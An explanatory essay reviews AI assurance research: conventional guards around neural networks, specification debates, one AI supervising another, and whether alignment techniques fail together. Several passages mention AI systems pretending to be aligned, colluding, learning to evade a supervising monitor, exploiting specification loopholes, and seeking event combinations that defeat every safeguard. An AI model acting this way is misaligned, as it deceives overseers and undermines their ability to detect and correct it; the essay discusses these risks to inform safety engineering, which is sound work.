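*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two approaches to making AI systems safe to rely on. In the "dependability" perspective, engineers trust a critical part only if they understand almost completely what it does, how it does it and the conditions it works in. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so they put simpler, conventional guards around it, as in the Simplex architecture. In the "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers try to make the network itself dependable by carefully choosing its training data, or by testing, analysing or restricting it. Bloomfield and Rushby see these as the ends of a spectrum and prefer to stay near the first.

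Engineers insist on understanding a system because tests alone prove little about its reliability. If all they know is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without a failure.

Engineers who understand a system's design can predict more from each test. Suppose analysis has already made them 95% confident that the system has no dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that n hours without a failure then support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. If a new type of aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to justify putting it into service, and a first year without a failure is enough to justify a second. Engineers who can't explain how a network works may not be justified in predicting ten times as far ahead as they have tested.

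A guard also needs accurate information about its surroundings. A drone can stay inside a permitted area with ordinary navigation equipment, so engineers can guard it without any AI. A self-driving car is harder to guard. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software's output to check the car's plans could have approved them.

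Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest three layers, modelled on nuclear plants. One AI system drives, a second with different perception software monitors for danger, and a conventional emergency brake acts last. For example, the driving system might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The brake would treat the object as an obstacle and stop the car abruptly, but the second system could have changed lanes earlier, so it makes emergency stops rarer. Because only the brake has to be dependable, the safety argument doesn't require the two AI systems to fail independently, which Bloomfield and Rushby think no feasible test could confirm.

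Even this design leaves gaps, because braking does not prevent every kind of accident. Guards are even harder to build for language models. If a model produces a plan or a program that a conventional tool can check, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. But a guard cannot tell from the text alone whether a request to rewrite an essay comes from a plagiarist or from someone writing in a second language. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most of the work people do. Their approach is therefore much more useful for systems with a specific job than for the general systems that cause the most concern.

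### Where the usual process breaks down

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that the requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets its specification and the safety requirements.
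8. Present the whole argument in an assurance case, a broader form of safety case.

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult because nobody knows in detail how the network works. General-purpose models also make steps 1 to 5 difficult, because their developers don't know where other people will use them.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in step 7, but step 5 has failed repeatedly. For example, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Ariane 501 was similar, since its units did what their specification required. If AI follows the same pattern, the most error-prone part of the job would remain even if we fully understood how networks work.

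They also criticised the AI safety frameworks that companies and governments had published by late 2024 for relying on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". None of the frameworks they examined mentioned guards or layered defences.

The criticism is now partly out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI both use layers of safeguards. But most of those layers are neural networks, so they would not count as dependable guards in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense. OpenAI's central control for stopping a research job is closer to one, although it still depends on something else to signal that there is a problem.

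### The case for making the network dependable

The trustworthiness perspective has produced fewer results at the highest levels of safety. Several groups working on autonomous systems want to list the hazards, write requirements and then collect enough training data to cover them all. Bloomfield and Rushby call this good practice but not yet a sufficient basis for trust. They think proofs about networks usually resemble a check that a program is free of certain errors, rather than a proof that the whole program is correct. Image classifiers also fall short, since even the best defended network on CIFAR-10 misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked photographs.

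Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this approach is still necessary where only a network can recognise the danger. It is also more promising where an occasional failure is tolerable. For example, a program that assesses loan applications could process each one several times, changing the race or gender, and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ, the program has probably used information it should have ignored. Such checks provide weak evidence by aviation standards, but with ordinary testing they might be enough for some uses.

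### Whether anyone can write the specification

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued for borrowing much more from other engineering fields. On Twitter in 2021, he wrote that if AI developers adopted the practices common in those fields, "we'll get there". He counted himself among the people worried about AI catastrophe, but called their rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, setting out the required behaviour and acceptable errors for each area of use.

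Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, quotes and replies to these posts. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm. He did not build high-reliability systems himself, but his colleagues did, including a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe. They had to know exactly what a device should do and what conditions it would meet, and how each component's properties affected the performance of the whole.

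They also used tests to check their own understanding as well as the device. Suppose engineers calculate that a bracket will bend 2 millimetres under a certain load, and it bends 3 without breaking. The bracket has passed, but the calculation is wrong, and it might be badly wrong under conditions they cannot test. The probe's makers could not test the component inside the Sun's outer atmosphere beforehand, yet it worked there the first time.

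Byrnes argues that AGI meets none of these conditions today. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed yet. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of.

But Byrnes still thinks developers need the rigour. AIs that can act freely in the world might take power irreversibly, so they would have to work the first time, like the probe. He suggests that a specification might have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but admits that he doesn't know how to write or test one. He also doubts that AI companies have the skill, culture, time or desire to do the work.

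One objection is that a specification only has to list what the AI must not do. Byrnes replies that an AI following the letter of such a list will find loopholes. If it follows the spirit, he argues, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules.

The reply about loopholes is persuasive, but the second is less persuasive because a specification also defines what counts as a failure. Anthropic's filters, for example, have to allow high-school chemistry and block help with obtaining restricted chemicals, and testers with only a one-line rule would argue about where the limit is. A long document may therefore make an AI's failures easier to measure even if it does not make the AI obey.

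Some commenters on the post also thought a partial specification was more practical than Byrnes suggested. One, who broadly agreed with him about AGI, pointed out that companies already write very long specifications for chatbots, covering topics from medical advice to whether the model is conscious. Another recommended the methods of the accident-prevention specialist Nancy Leveson, in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the states that make them possible. For example, to prevent lightning from striking a device, they make sure it is never outside in a thunderstorm. This approach resembles a Simplex guard's use of recoverable states, and it works only if someone can recognise the dangerous states in advance.

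### Narrow tasks and many agents

Another commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as getting a language model to resist certain kinds of hacking 99.99% of the time. Car makers can build safer cars without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compared this to testing a car below 10 kilometres per hour on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. He distinguished reliability from robustness and thought language models were much better at reliability.

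Experiments with Go programs support both sides. KataGo beat ordinary opponents but kept losing to newly trained attackers, while a simple rule about passing completely stopped one kind of attack in tests. Narrow tasks therefore suit the older methods, as long as nobody assumes the results extend to other conditions.

A commenter with experience of reliable computer networks thought that having many AIs would help, because engineers could build a reliable system from unreliable parts if 99.9% of the AIs behaved well, or if all of them behaved well 99.9% of the time. But a vote among the AIs would remove only the failures they don't share, and copies of one model are likely to misbehave in many of the same situations.

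Cost is another obstacle. An engineer who had worked on large cloud systems wrote that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each improvement becomes far more expensive and forces developers to leave out features, make changes more slowly and monitor the system more closely. The engineer expected competitors to overtake any company that accepted these trade-offs.

### Using one AI to watch another

In *Godzilla Strategies*, John Wentworth (2022) objects to plans in which one AI supervises another, two AIs debate, or one AI helps to design the next. The title comes from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, who wrote that using software to correct faulty hardware is like asking Godzilla to protect Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth argues that such plans cannot recover from unexpected problems, because people rely on the supervising AI to spot problems they can't spot themselves,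 so nobody notices if it fails.

Several commenters objected that computers already correct faulty hardware all the time. One worked for a company whose storage products detect and repair errors at many levels, and noted that each new generation of storage works even though its hardware makes more errors. Another listed common safeguards:

- A watchdog circuit restarts a processor that has stopped responding.
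- Three computers vote before they activate anything dangerous.
- A tiny processor on the main power line can switch off a much more complicated system.

The commenter from the storage company proposed a similar limit for AI. The supervising AI would be able to do nothing except shut down the new AI. If it missed a problem, people would be no worse off than without it, unless relying on it had made them careless. The commenter also warned that using the supervisor repeatedly in training could teach the new AI to avoid detection.

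The commenter who listed the safeguards multiplied the chance that the first AI fails by the chance that the second misses the failure. This is correct only if the second figure is the chance of a miss *when the first AI has failed*. Suppose the first AI fails once in 100 tasks and the second misses 1% of ordinary test problems. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected failure in 10,000 tasks. But if the second AI misses half of the first one's real failures because both have the same blind spot, the true rate is one in 200.

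Another reply was that failures that are neither random nor independent belong to security, not safety engineering. Suppose a computer stores the numbers 4, 7 and 9 with their total, 20. If a random fault changes the 7 to an 8, the total no longer matches. An attacker who makes the same change can also change the total to 21. Voting has the same weakness, since it assumes that most of the computers have not been tampered with. An AI with harmful goals might look for the combination of events that defeats every safeguard, however unlikely that combination would be by chance.

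Wentworth added that error correction has a mature mathematical theory behind it, while AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) does not. He also said he mainly opposed AI supervision as the *primary* means of safety. He thought that if researchers had good tools for understanding what goes on inside an AI, those tools would provide most of the safety and a supervising AI would add little. He expected many AI detectors to fail together as soon as the system they monitored began using a new kind of reasoning.

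The distinction between safety and security is sound, but backups are still useful against attackers. Cryptographers assume intelligent attackers and still combine two methods of agreeing on a key, because breaking one does not break the other. However, they can't estimate the chance that both will fail by multiplying failure rates measured in ordinary use. The tiny processor on the power line is also a better design for a backup than a second large AI, because its simplicity leaves an attacker less to exploit, but something still has to recognise when to switch off the power.

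### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much protection developers gain by combining alignment techniques. If each of ten techniques has a 10% chance of failing, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but once in ten if they always fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

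- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person divides hard tasks into parts that weaker models can do, then trains a stronger model on the results.
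- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the internal signals for concepts such as honesty and alter them.
- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.

They then consider seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot or will not accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
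| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour elsewhere | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
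| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training | All except Scientist AI | – |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they have almost all the same weaknesses. Adding AI feedback to human feedback therefore gives little protection against these conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition threatens both. However, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose model, and it is uncertain whether the two techniques would work well together. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but competing companies have little reason to accept their costs.

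Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument rather than measurement, and they call them exploratory and highly uncertain. For instance, they think AI feedback would not prevent narrow training from causing wider misbehaviour, mainly because it changes a model in much the same way as human feedback does. Their written discussion is less favourable than their table in some places. They write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, and they count large gains in ability as a weakness of Scientist AI.

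Two techniques that share a weakness don't always fail together. One may still work when the other fails, as with separately written programs that are more likely to fail on the same inputs. We can't tell from the table how often this happens, because it doesn't include how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails under that condition.

The analysis covers only methods of training and design. Dung and Mai consider monitoring and safety tests promising additions because they work so differently. They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to a more dependable one that fails in the same conditions. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails 10% of the time. If they add one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does too, both fail in 5% of cases. If they instead add one that fails 20% of the time,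 independently of the first, both fail in only 2%.
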